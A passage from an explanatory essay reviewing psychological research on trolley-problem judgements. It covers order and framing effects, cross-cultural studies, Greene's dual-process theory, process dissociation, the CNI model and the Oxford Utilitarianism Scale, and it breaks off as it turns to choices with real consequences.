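Philosophers did no better than the other academics. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case, then made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over each case and distinguished between the cases more often, but order affected them just as much. Order also affected the 77% of philosophers who knew the trolley problem, the 20% who claimed expertise on it and the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Among professors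 specialising in ethics, the proportion who rated the two cases alike rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the researchers warn against making much of it.

They found their own result surprising, and said they still wouldn't expect Thomson to treat the two cases alike in one order and differently in the other. Kauppinen correctly predicted that judgements about Footbridge would hold up better than judgements about Switch. The results didn't support his prediction that order would matter less as conditions came closer to philosophical reflection, but a minute and a half in front of a web page is still much less reflection than a seminar or a year spent writing a paper involves.

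Order may affect the principles people endorse as well as their verdicts, but the evidence is mixed. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first and 46% after reading it second. The later study did not find this effect (the figures were 59% and 62%), although only 66 of its philosophers had answered under conditions close to the original ones. Its result for non-philosophers is more suggestive, with 60% endorsing double effect after reading about the push and 50% after reading about the trapdoor. The doctrine treats the two cases the same way, since the victim is a means in both, so some people apparently endorsed it to explain a reaction that was due to the pushing.

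### Changing the words

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording with a famous problem in which a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In this problem and a matching one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the programmes were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they were described by how many would die. Among other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

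The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be reasonable, because a reader can take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on the problem presumably know the numbers are exact, so if Mandel were right, they should have shown a smaller effect.

Trolley cases are less sensitive to this kind of rewording. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and lay people. One of their stories is a version of the Switch case with a shark in place of the trolley. Carl, on a pier, can make a noise that draws the shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will kill a fisherman on the way. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated a version of the claim that mentioned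 the fisherman being killed instead.

The change of ending significantly affected lay people but not philosophers. This is one of the few results in which philosophers seem to have an advantage, but in the discussion under the article, one of the two researchers conceded that it would lose significance after a correction for testing several effects at once. Over all five stories, framing affected both groups. It affected lay people somewhat more, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Among the individual stories, only the disease problem showed a clear effect on philosophers.

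Horvath and Wiegmann also failed to find an effect that earlier researchers had reported in philosophers, a tendency to judge an act differently depending on whether they or someone else would perform it. Findings of instability can therefore fail to replicate, so one positive result isn't enough. They conclude that researchers would have to establish philosophers' expertise separately for each irrelevant factor, since nobody can tell without experiments which factors philosophers resist.

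A reader of the article objected that "being killed" hints at an intention to kill, and acts done with that intention are usually wrong. If so, the lay people were applying a sensible rule of thumb to a case where it misleads them. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the story suggests Carl wants the fisherman dead.

A more drastic rewording had a much larger effect. Petko Kusev and his colleagues (2016) thought the usual stories spell out what happens if you act but are vague about what happens if you don't. They added to the story that the only way to save the lone workman is to leave the switch alone, in which case the five will die. According to the Psychonomic Society's summary, the odds that people would choose to save the five were nearly 20 times higher with the fuller description. An increase of that size would, for example, raise the share choosing to save the five from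 30% to about 90%. People still preferred using the switch to pushing, by odds of about five to one.

The researchers changed the answers as well as the story, so their result doesn't show that people are utilitarians once they have all the facts. Instead of saying yes or no to hitting the switch, participants chose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one. Hardly anyone describes doing nothing as sacrificing five people, and those who think killing is worse than letting die would say that the new wording removes that distinction. To find out how much of the effect came from the extra information, researchers would have to add it to the story and keep the yes-or-no question.

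### Arguments against the usual answer

Changing an answer because of a good argument might show open-mindedness rather than instability. Corral and Rutchick (2023) studied the effect of arguments in four experiments with about 3,600 people in total. Each participant read either Switch or Footbridge and rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it was to sacrifice the one person. Before answering, some read a list of arguments against the verdict most people give and ticked those they were considering.

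Reading the opposing arguments lowered approval for Switch in all four experiments, by at least a third of a standard deviation. It made a reliable difference for Footbridge in only one. Arguments in favour of the usual verdict had no effect on either case, perhaps because people had already thought of them. A two-minute wait made no difference by itself, but the shift was largest among people who read the arguments about Switch and then waited. In the last experiment, their average approval was 3.7, compared with 4.3 for those who answered straight after reading.

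That detail is some evidence that the participants were thinking, and not only trying to please an experimenter who showed them nine arguments on one side. Two idle minutes would probably not make them more eager to please. It also helps explain why the delay in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study had so little effect, since people left to reflect alone seem to go over the reasons they already have.

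These results fit the ones about order. Disapproval in Footbridge stays stable when people first consider other cases or read arguments, whereas approval in Switch falls after either. A survey that reports 85% approval in Switch and 85% disapproval in Footbridge hides this difference in stability.

### The same cases in many countries

Most of the people in these experiments were Americans or Europeans. To find out whether people elsewhere judge the same way, we have to compare how they rank the cases separately from how much they approve of each. People in two countries may both judge Switch more acceptable than Footbridge, yet differ in how much they approve of either.

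There is good evidence that people in different countries rank the dilemmas in the same order. Edmond Awad and his colleagues (2020) asked about 70,000 people in 42 countries about Switch, Loop and Footbridge. In every country, approval was highest for Switch and lowest for Footbridge, with Loop between them. As *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) points out, Awad's team took this to mean that the ranking comes from basic thought processes and not from cultural norms, but offered no evidence for that. People everywhere could also have learned the ranking, since pushing someone off a high place hurts them in every country.

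Bence Bago and his colleagues (2022) looked at the features behind the ranking by repeating Greene's experiments on personal force and intention. Eötvös Loránd University's *Would you sacrifice a human to save five others?* (2022) gives the scale of the project, in which a network of researchers analysed answers from more than 27,000 people in 45 countries. Everywhere, people found the sacrifice less acceptable when the agent had to use his own strength. The evidence that force matters most when the victim is also a means was clear in Western countries but inconclusive in Eastern and Southern ones. So the aversion to pushing looks universal, and the more specific pattern that Greene found may not be. (The university also announced that physical intervention makes people feel guilty or ashamed anywhere in the world. Ratings of acceptability can't show that.)

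In Awad's survey, people in China, Japan and Korea were less willing to sacrifice one person to save others than people in Europe, Australia and the Americas were. The online magazine The Swaddle reports two possible explanations. People in close-knit communities may find it more disturbing to sacrifice a member for the sake of the rest, or people who move easily between social groups may find it easier to speak their minds. Only the first explanation involves a difference in moral attitudes. If the second is right, East Asians may think much the same as people in the other regions but be more careful about saying so.

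Differences between countries in the level of approval are also harder to trust than the ranking of cases. If the word for "acceptable" is a little stronger in one language, or people in one country avoid the ends of a scale, the ratings of every case shift together, which changes the level but not the ranking. We cannot compare levels across studies either. More than half of Awad's participants would push the man in Footbridge, against 11% in Hauser's survey, though both were large online surveys. Awad's participants were volunteers on the Moral Machine website, so they were not a cross-section of their countries.

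Comparing judgements between even two countries is difficult. The philosophers Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö found in 2012 that 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese people would act in Switch, compared with 39% and 22% in Footbridge. The 2025 study compared 94 English and 94 Chinese people, recruited online and, for many of the Chinese, through acquaintances of earlier participants. Participants rated how likely they were to act, from 0 to 100, and estimated how many people in 100 would find the act acceptable.

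Both the Chinese and the English participants were more willing to act in Switch than in Footbridge, and it made no difference whether the trolley would kill people or only injure them. The overall difference between the two nationalities was not significant. But the Chinese participants were less likely to say they would act themselves (by 0.28 of a standard deviation). They also gave lower answers than the English in Switch (by 0.31), with little difference in Footbridge (0.07 lower). One sentence in the published results reverses the direction for Switch, but the abstract and the discussion both match the direction given here.

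The researchers think that Chinese people worry more about what others will think. They cite an earlier study by Gold, in which the most common reason Chinese participants gave for leaving the switch alone was that they had no right to intervene. That answer could reflect fear of blame, as the researchers suppose, but it could equally be a sincere moral view, close to Thomson's later position. The two groups also differed in age and sex. The Chinese participants were 27 on average and two-thirds were women, while the English participants were 40 on average and about half were women. The Swaddle notes that women and younger people are generally less willing to sacrifice one person for five, so these differences may explain some of the gap.

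The choice of question also affects the results. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* also discusses research by Robert Kurzban and colleagues in which 52.5% of people said they would sacrifice the one and 65.7% said that doing so would be wrong. At least some people therefore said they would do something they considered wrong. In the 2025 study, by contrast, people were less willing to act than they thought others would find acceptable. A country could look more or less utilitarian than its neighbour just because researchers there asked a different question. Gold reviewed 14 cross-cultural studies in 2023 and called the evidence mixed, though she thought it plausible that real differences exist.

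### Before calling an answer an attitude

A researcher who wants to infer people's attitudes from their answers should vary the order of the cases and separately report each person's answer to the first case they saw, as Hauser and his colleagues did. This takes no extra effort and gives a baseline that no earlier case has influenced.

Varying the order of the dilemmas shows only that groups differ. Finding out which people have a settled view requires asking the same people again some weeks later, preferably with different wording. When researchers did this with choices about which patient should get a kidney, a fair number of people contradicted themselves.

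For comparisons between countries, one translator should translate the questions and another should translate them back, revising until the back-translation matches the original, as the 2025 study did. Asking everyone in English would be worse, because people accept the sacrifice more readily in a foreign language and the researcher would mistake an effect of language for one of culture. Even a good translation leaves some doubt about how strong each word is, which is another reason to rely more on differences between cases than on a country's average.

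People also need a way to say that they are unsure. The six-point scale used in Göttingen had no midpoint, so participants who were torn had to choose a side, and the previous case may have been enough to sway them. The Swaddle reports that many East Asian participants hesitated to give a straightforward answer because they found the dilemma itself morally questionable. A forced choice records these participants as supporting or opposing turning the trolley, when they may think that nobody should be asked to choose. Researchers who offer an "unsure" option still need to ask again, because people do not always know how firm their views are. The judgements of philosophers who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that they had a stable opinion shifted as much as those of the other philosophers.

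## What response times, brain measures and statistical models show

Two people can consistently give the same answer to Footbridge for different reasons. One might say that you should push the man because she has compared five deaths with one and reluctantly decided that five are worse, and another because the thought of killing a stranger doesn't trouble him. A survey would count both answers as utilitarian. To find out why people give such answers, psychologists have timed their responses, scanned their brains and fitted statistical models to their answers to dozens of dilemmas.

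### Greene's dual-process theory

According to Greene's dual-process theory, an automatic emotional reaction to the idea of harming someone favours refusing the sacrifice, while slower, effortful reasoning about harms and benefits favours making it. The emotional reaction is weak in Switch, so most people follow the reasoning, but it is strong in Footbridge, where anyone who approves of the push has to overrule it. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, stress that the theory treats the two processes as independent, so a person may accept the sacrifice because she reasons well or because harm doesn't upset her much.

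Greene and his colleagues published their first evidence in 2001. They used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, to scan two groups of nine people as they answered 60 questions, some moral and some practical. They called a dilemma "personal" if the agent would seriously injure a particular person by more than just diverting an existing threat. (Greene later moved away from this definition, and his experiment with poles and trapdoors pointed to personal force instead.) Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. People also took longer to approve of the harm in these dilemmas than to reject it, as expected if they had to overcome a first reaction.

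A second scanning study, in 2004, focused on dilemmas that people find hard. In one, you are hiding with other villagers from soldiers who will kill everyone they find. Your baby starts to cry, and you can keep it quiet only by smothering it. When people approved of such acts, they showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, problem-solving and self-control.

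Brain scans show only that some activity accompanies an answer, but studying people with brain damage can reveal more about causes. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and his colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which people need for normal social emotions such as guilt and compassion. The patients judged impersonal dilemmas much as other people did, but they were more willing to approve of directly harming someone to save a larger number. A year later, Greene's team had people watch for a particular digit on a screen while they judged dilemmas. The extra task slowed utilitarian responses but not other responses, and it did not make utilitarian responses less common.

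### Trouble with the early evidence

Greene's team wrote many of the 2001 dilemmas, and in some of them the greater good does not conflict with anything. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, cites one about murdering an annoying architect, an act no utilitarian would recommend. Nearly everyone rejects the murder, and quick refusals of this kind can create a difference in response times on their own.

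Suppose that 20 people judge a hard dilemma. Ten approve, ten refuse, and all of them take 7 seconds. In a second dilemma, the same 20 people all refuse to murder the architect, taking 4 seconds each. The average approval takes 7 seconds and the average refusal takes (10 × 7 + 20 × 4) ÷ 30, or 5 seconds. Refusing looks 2 seconds faster, although the people who refused in the hard dilemma were no quicker than those who approved. These figures are invented, but Jonathan McGuire and his colleagues found this kind of item effect when they reanalysed the original response times in 2009. Once they left out the dilemmas in which hardly anyone had approved, the difference in response time between approving and refusing disappeared. Greene accepted the criticism and relied on his later evidence instead.

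Many later researchers kept only "high-conflict" dilemmas, on which people disagree. This excludes the architect case, but also Transplant, because almost everybody condemns the surgeon. Kahane objects that researchers should choose dilemmas by their content, and that few cases set saving more lives against a refusal to kill as clearly as Transplant does.

Alejandro Rosas and Koenigs pointed out that high-conflict dilemmas also have flaws. In some, the sacrifice saves the agent's own life. In others, the victim would die anyway or is to blame for the danger. The crying baby dilemma has the first two features, since the soldiers will kill both you and the baby if they hear it. Someone might smother the baby to save himself, or because it would die anyway, without caring much about how many people survive. Kahane thinks this casts doubt on the supposed utilitarian leanings of psychopaths and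 the patients with brain damage.

Experiments that interfere with reasoning have given mixed results. Researchers have hurried people, distracted them, kept them awake and printed the dilemmas in hard-to-read fonts. Patil and colleagues cite 12 papers that found the pattern predicted by the dual-process theory and 10 that did not, including Greene's own study with the digits. This tally doesn't account for the size and quality of the experiments, but it is hardly strong support for the theory. Electrical and magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex has also produced mixed results. Even if that area contributes to utilitarian responses, it might do so by helping people either to compare the deaths or to suppress their distress.

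People also probably don't need slow reasoning to notice that five deaths are worse than one. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, compared dilemmas in which saving more lives meant doing harm with dilemmas in which avoiding harm also saved more lives. People who refused to do harm were less confident when doing harm would have saved more lives, and a demanding second task did not remove this loss of confidence. They seem to have been sensitive to the number of lives without much deliberation, even though they still refused to do harm.

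### From how people judge to how they should

Suppose that Greene is nevertheless right about the two processes. He thinks that this gives us a reason to favour utilitarianism, and one version of his argument goes roughly like this:

1. The emotional reaction that makes people refuse a sacrifice depends on whether the harm is up close and personal.
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
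3. The reaction therefore depends on something morally irrelevant, so we should give the refusals less weight than the calculations.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the argument does not depend on the neuroscience. Its second premise is a moral judgement, which Greene has to reach by reflection rather than experiment. If we already know that closeness is irrelevant, we can dismiss any verdict that depends on it, whether the process behind the verdict was quick and emotional or slow, and wherever in the brain it took place. Berker also points out that the process behind utilitarian responses might be faulty. Deontologists will say that it misses something important by only adding up the deaths, and brain scans cannot show that they are wrong.

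Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise, but answers that science can still supply the factual one, which may be far from obvious to the people making the judgements. He gets some support from the people who disowned the influence of physical contact once researchers pointed it out. But that evidence came from questionnaires, so Berker can accept that it matters what people are responding to and still deny that it matters which part of the brain they use.

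Greene's other argument, that automatic reactions are a poor guide to unfamiliar problems, does not rely on the premise about closeness, but it assumes that deliberate reasoning handles those problems better. Someone who thinks such reasoning leaves out the victim's rights won't accept that assumption either.

### Separating concern for outcomes from refusal to harm

The woman who compared the deaths and the man who wasn't troubled both accept a sacrifice that saves lives. If the sacrifice is pointless, she should refuse it, while he may still accept. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) uses this difference to measure the two inclinations separately, with a method from memory research called process dissociation.

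Participants judge two sets of dilemmas. In one set the harm pays, in the sense that it prevents greater harm, as in Footbridge. In the other it doesn't. Let U stand for concern for outcomes and D for refusal to harm, each measured as a probability. The model assumes that:

- With probability U, concern for outcomes settles the answer. The person rejects the harm when it does not pay and accepts it when it does.
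- Otherwise, with probability D, refusal to harm settles the answer, and the person rejects the harm in both sets.
- If neither settles the answer, the person accepts the harm in both sets.

There are two ways to reject a harm that does not pay, but only one way to reject a harm that does:

P(reject, harm does not pay) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject, harm pays) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves U. Suppose a woman rejects 80% of the harms that wouldn't lead to a better overall outcome and 50% of those that would. Then U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Since (1 − 0.30)D = 0.50, D is 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.71. The table compares her with two other invented people.

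| Person | Rejects harm that does not pay | Rejects harm that pays | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Ben | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Carl | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

Ana, Ben and Carl would look equally utilitarian in an ordinary trolley study, because each accepts half of the sacrifices that save lives. But Carl accepts just as many sacrifices that achieve nothing, so the number of lives saved does not influence his judgements. Ben cares more about outcomes than Ana does and is also more reluctant to do harm.

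Conway and Gawronski found that distracting people lowered U without changing D, and encouraging empathy raised D without changing U, as the dual-process theory predicts. Patil and colleagues then examined how differences in people's reasoning related to their moral judgements, in eight studies with 4,204 participants. They measured reasoning with questionnaires, performance tests and brain anatomy, and used process dissociation in several of the studies. People who reasoned better or more habitually were more inclined towards utilitarian answers, but they were no less averse to doing harm. So reasoning does not seem to help people accept sacrifices simply by reducing their aversion to harm.

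The eight studies are better evidence than the early response times because they used more people, more dilemmas and a statistical method that allows for differences between items. But they are still correlational, so good reasoners may approve of more sacrifices because of something else about them, such as their education, rather than because they reasoned about the case.

The exact values of U and D also depend on the assumption that concern for outcomes comes first, which researchers can't test from the answers. If refusal to harm comes first instead, P(reject, harm pays) is simply D. Ana's answers then give D = 0.50 and U = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, so she now scores higher on concern for outcomes than on refusal to harm. Researchers can reasonably use the method to compare people or conditions, but they shouldn't conclude from it that someone is "71% deontological".

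### The CNI model

In trolley cases, a person who refuses to do harm also does nothing. Process dissociation therefore can't distinguish someone who objects to killing from someone who prefers not to get involved. In a different version of Footbridge, the man is about to fall in front of the trolley by accident. His body would stop it and save the five, but you could grab his arm. Someone who thinks we must protect the person in front of us will grab it, while someone who prefers to do nothing will let him fall.

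*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, by Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, introduced the CNI model to tell these two people apart. The letters stand for sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research using the model, including 67 studies with 16,532 participants.

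Every dilemma comes in four versions. In one dilemma, a hospital director has a patient, a foreign student, with a contagious virus. In two versions, he can stop the virus from spreading with a drug that will kill the student, so a norm against killing forbids him to act. In the other two, he can save the student by sending her home for treatment, at the risk of spreading the virus, so a norm of saving life requires him to act. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version of each pair and causes only stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether acting does more good than harm.

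The model works through the three tendencies in order, as a probability tree. Each row of the table is a path through the tree.

| What settles the answer | Probability | Kill her to prevent deaths | Kill her to prevent cramps | Save her and risk cramps | Save her and risk deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | C | Act | Don't act | Act | Don't act |
| Norms | (1 − C)N | Don't act | Don't act | Act | Act |
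| Preference for inaction | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| None of these | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | Act | Act | Act | Act |

Killing the student to prevent deaths has the same structure as Footbridge. Two of the paths lead to action there, so:

P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

For example, if C is 0.2, N is 0.4 and I is 0.6, the probability of acting is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.39. The other three versions have their own equations, and a computer program finds the values of C, N and I whose predictions come closest to people's answers in all four.

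The model has changed the usual account of psychopathy. In a meta-analysis, Gawronski and Ng found that people who score higher on psychopathy are less sensitive to norms (correlation −0.45) and slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.15). Like Carl, they approve of more sacrifices without caring more about the people saved.

It may also explain why asking "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?" has produced inconsistent differences. When people decide what they would do, they are less sensitive to norms than when they judge what is acceptable, but they are also more inclined to do nothing. In a trolley case, these changes push the answer in opposite directions and can cancel out.

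Researchers have also used the model to test whether findings from trolley research hold up. Researchers in Poland gave some people alcohol, others juice and others juice that smelled of alcohol. The alcohol had no significant effect on C, N or I, or on answers to Switch and Footbridge, so the correlation Railton mentions between drinking and willingness to push probably has some other cause. Reading the dilemmas in a foreign language also had no reliable effect on C, N or I. In ordinary trolley studies, it makes people very slightly more willing to accept a sacrifice, but only in cases like Footbridge.

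Scores for consequences and norms are fairly stable. When American participants answered the dilemmas again after a month, their first and second scores correlated at 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms, which is fairly good evidence that these scores reflect lasting attitudes. The correlation for preference for inaction was only 0.41, partly because the model measures it less reliably.

Gawronski and Ng also use the model to argue against Greene's dual-process theory. If refusals come from automatic emotion, thinking harder should make people more sensitive to consequences without changing anything else the model measures. But people who thought more were also more sensitive to norms, with a correlation of 0.12 for norms and 0.08 for consequences. This doesn't fit the theory, though both correlations are tiny. Even the larger one accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people,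 and the confidence intervals overlap too much to say which is really larger.

### What critics say about the CNI model

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin found that participants often disagree with the researchers about which option has the better consequences or which one a norm requires. Gawronski and his colleagues reply that their CNI model describes patterns in people's answers, not their thoughts, so a person can answer in line with a norm without having it in mind. This reply defends the model's calculations but weakens any inference from the scores to people's values. On this reading, a high score for sensitivity to norms (N) shows that someone's answers change in a certain way between versions of a dilemma, and we need other evidence to say that she cares about the norm.

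Baron and Goodwin also object that the model depends on what they call perverse responses. In two of the four versions, consequences and norms favour the same answer, and nobody has an obvious moral reason to give the other one, which would mean killing the student to prevent stomach cramps or leaving her to die for the same purpose. Yet the model can't estimate the preference for inaction if nobody gives such answers. Gawronski and Ng dislike the word "perverse" because they think researchers should explain these answers rather than scold people for them, but they accept the statistical point. Some of the answers may come from people who misread the question or clicked at random.

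The order of the tree is arbitrary, as it is in process dissociation. Gawronski and his colleagues reanalysed their original data with norms placed before consequences, and all the original results held. This makes comparisons between groups more trustworthy, but not the size of any single score.

The model also assumes that people are as sensitive to a norm against killing as to a norm of saving life. This seems unlikely, since most people think killing is worse than letting die. Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and Karl Christoph Klauer tested the assumption by adding an option to skip a dilemma, and found that the norm of saving life was the stronger of the two. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip caused this odd result, but they call the concern justified and are working on a method that doesn't need the assumption.

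The four versions of the hospital example also differ in how certain their outcomes are. The drug is sure to kill the student and will effectively stop the virus, whereas sending her home creates only "a considerable risk" that the virus will spread. In four experiments that Gawronski and Ng describe, people paid less attention to consequences when the outcomes were uncertain. Some of what the model attributes to a change of norm may therefore come from a change in certainty.

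### Is a utilitarian response utilitarian?

All these models treat concern for outcomes as the utilitarian part of a person's answer. Kahane thinks even this goes too far, because preventing harm and saving more people when we can are also part of common-sense morality. Common-sense morality includes rules against harming people too, but most of us don't treat them as absolute. Few people accept Kant's view that you must not lie even to prevent a murder. A person who approves of turning the trolley may think that saving five lives outweighs a rule she otherwise accepts.

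Someone who would push the man has set aside only one moral rule, whereas utilitarians hold that we must always maximise welfare, count strangers and animals equally, and reject every rule that stands in the way. Kahane cites evidence that people who accept sacrifices are no readier than others to reject the rule against lying. They are not especially impartial either, since ordinary people approve of a sacrifice more readily when it would save their own lives. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* similarly reports that all the participants preferred to save more lives, but that this preference depended strongly on how deserving they thought the people were, which a strict utilitarian would ignore.

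Kahane and his colleagues later devised the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures two parts of a utilitarian outlook with separate sets of statements:

- **Instrumental harm** is the willingness to harm some people for the sake of a greater good. One statement is that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others.
- **Impartial beneficence** is concern for everyone's welfare, however distant they are. One statement is that you must give up your own leg if this is the only way to save somebody's life in an emergency.

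Among ordinary people, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to have more empathy and to care more about future generations, while those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to have less empathy and more psychopathic traits. Among moral philosophers, however, the two were closely correlated, which suggests that a theory is needed to connect them. Trolley answers correlated with instrumental harm but not reliably with impartial beneficence, as Kahane would expect.

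In 2018, Conway, Greene and two colleagues defended the label "utilitarian". They said they apply it to responses that favour the greater good, whatever the person's reasons or philosophy. On this usage, the fact that few people are utilitarians is no objection. They also questioned Kahane's evidence. Using process dissociation, they found that people with antisocial traits had less aversion to harm but no more concern for outcomes, and that ordinary people's utilitarian responses partly reflected a moral concern to minimise harm. Philosophers who called themselves consequentialists were also especially likely to accept sacrifices.

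The disagreement about the label is partly about words, and Kahane could accept most of these findings, since he already thinks that ordinary people care about saving more lives. Caring about the greater good in an emergency is not the same as believing that one must always maximise it. But the findings count against a cruder claim that people sometimes draw from his work, that those who would push the man are mostly just callous.

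Results from the CNI model are a problem for both sides. Across six studies, people who scored high on instrumental harm were less sensitive to norms, with a correlation of −0.44. Neither they nor people who scored high on impartial beneficence were reliably more sensitive to consequences. Gawronski and Ng compare this to the gap between what people say and what they do. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because answers to hypothetical dilemmas are also things people say.

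Impartial beneficence was associated with a weaker preference for inaction (−0.14), which Gawronski and Ng take as evidence against Kahane. This also fits what McHugh and colleagues found about impartial concern. Trolley answers therefore have some connection to impartial concern, but it is too weak to show from a single answer how much a person cares about strangers.

### Dividing pain between one person and several

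A person may also refuse to sacrifice someone because it seems unfair to load so much harm onto one individual. Process dissociation and the CNI model have no separate place for this motive. Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, designed a task to bring it out. (Fairness also mattered to people who had to decide who would get real electric shocks.)

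Sixty-eight volunteers from a university community in South Korea decided how long other people would undergo a cold-pressor test, which causes pain with near-freezing water. The volunteers first tried the test themselves for 20 seconds. In each trial, they chose between a long test for one person and a shorter one for each of three or four people. The single person's test was always at least as long as each group member's, but no longer than the group's total. A typical choice might be between 100 seconds for one person and 60 seconds for each of four people, 240 seconds in all.

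In Zoh and colleagues' study, hurting one person caused less total pain than spreading the pain over a group. They call spreading the pain the Rawlsian choice, after John Rawls's idea that a just society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Participants made that choice in 59% of trials. On average, participants' choices added 68 seconds of pain compared with the alternatives, to spare one person a larger share.

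In two-thirds of the trials, one option took effect unless the participant pressed a button. If people were generally reluctant to cause harm actively, they should have tended to leave this default in place. They did so more often only when the default was to spread the pain. But this is weak evidence against a refusal to do harm, because somebody had to suffer in every trial. Participants only directed the pain, as the bystander does in Switch, and never had to use one person as a means of saving the others.

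The researchers compared several models of the choices, and the best one calculates the advantage of hurting the one like this:

Advantage = (1 − α) × (group's total − pain of the one) − α × (pain of the one − pain of each group member + φ)

The parameter α is the weight a person gives to the worst-off individual. A person with an α of 0 considers only total suffering, while one with an α of 1 considers only how much the worst-off individual suffers. The parameter φ shifts the point at which an unequal burden becomes unacceptable. A φ of −10 means that the one person may suffer 10 seconds longer than the others before the inequality counts against that option.

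For the participants as a group, α was about 0.95 and φ about −10. In the choice between 100 seconds of pain for one person and 60 seconds each for four, the advantage is 0.05 × 140 − 0.95 × 30, or −21.5, so the model predicts that people will spread the pain across the four. If the one person would suffer for only 70 seconds, the advantage is 0.05 × 170 − 0.95 × 0, or 8.5, and the model predicts that people will choose to have that person suffer. Individual values of φ varied widely and did not correlate significantly with α.

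Zoh and colleagues interpret φ as a person's idea of a burden that everybody could reasonably agree to. They may be right, but because φ is a constant, it will reflect any steady leaning towards one option, whatever the reason. The researchers could support their interpretation by asking participants which burdens a person could fairly refuse and checking whether the answers match φ.

They also scanned the participants and had usable data from 52. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction and two frontal areas was higher when the one stood to suffer more relative to each group member. The researchers link these areas to thinking about other people's minds. In the caudate and cingulate gyrus, which the researchers link to weighing up value, people with similar values of φ showed similar responses to the one's pain. These results fit the idea of two separate concerns, but each of these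 areas has other functions too, so activity there can't prove that participants were imagining the victim's point of view. Zoh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set the sample size in advance, that a larger study should repeat the work, and that their results may not hold outside South Korea.

Nobody suffered because of the choices, since the other group of participants was a cover story. The volunteers rated their belief in the story at about 4 out of 5 on average, so most probably chose as if the pain were real.

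Zoh and colleagues suggest that some earlier researchers may have mistaken concern for the worst-off person for an absolute rule against doing harm. This can't be the main explanation of Footbridge, because somebody dies whatever you do, and the man you push loses no more than each of the five would. When the harm to the one equals the harm to each of the others, the model, with its typical parameter values, favours sacrificing the one. Everyone at risk in a trolley case stands to lose the same amount, so these cases can't show whether someone who would turn the trolley would also let one stranger suffer terribly to spare five others a moderate pain.

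## Choices with real consequences

People who answer a trolley question know that nobody will live or die because of what they say. Critics therefore doubt the external validity of the answers, which is the extent to which they hold outside the study. Christopher Bauman and his colleagues raised such doubts in 2014, and *Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2024) cites them for the complaint that the trolley problem is artificial, implausible and detached from any decision people face.

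Making a story more realistic does not give participants' answers real consequences, and a choice with real consequences can still be as odd as any trolley case. Several teams have addressed the lack of consequences by letting participants decide who gets a shock, a meal, a course of medicine or a dollar. Their results differ on whether hypothetical answers predict what people do.

### Why a sincere answer need not predict an act

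A man who sincerely says that a bystander may turn the trolley can still be unwilling to turn it himself. His saying that a bystander must turn it, or must not, would be better evidence of what he would do, but only if he usually acts as he thinks he must. Colman, Gold and Pulford suggest in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (2019) that people deciding what to do consider more than what is permissible. The man might worry about being blamed, for example, or feel that it is not his place to interfere.

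Asking "Would you turn it?" avoids this difficulty, but he then has to forecast his own behaviour, which people do badly. Colman and colleagues mention two reasons. Calm people don't fully appreciate how strong feelings will change what they want, and people overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be. In a 2012 experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, people said they would give up more money to spare someone mild electric shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real.

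Self-interest could also explain FeldmanHall's result, since being generous in a questionnaire costs no money. It is a much less likely explanation in trolley cases, where the agent neither gains nor loses money.

### One mouse or five

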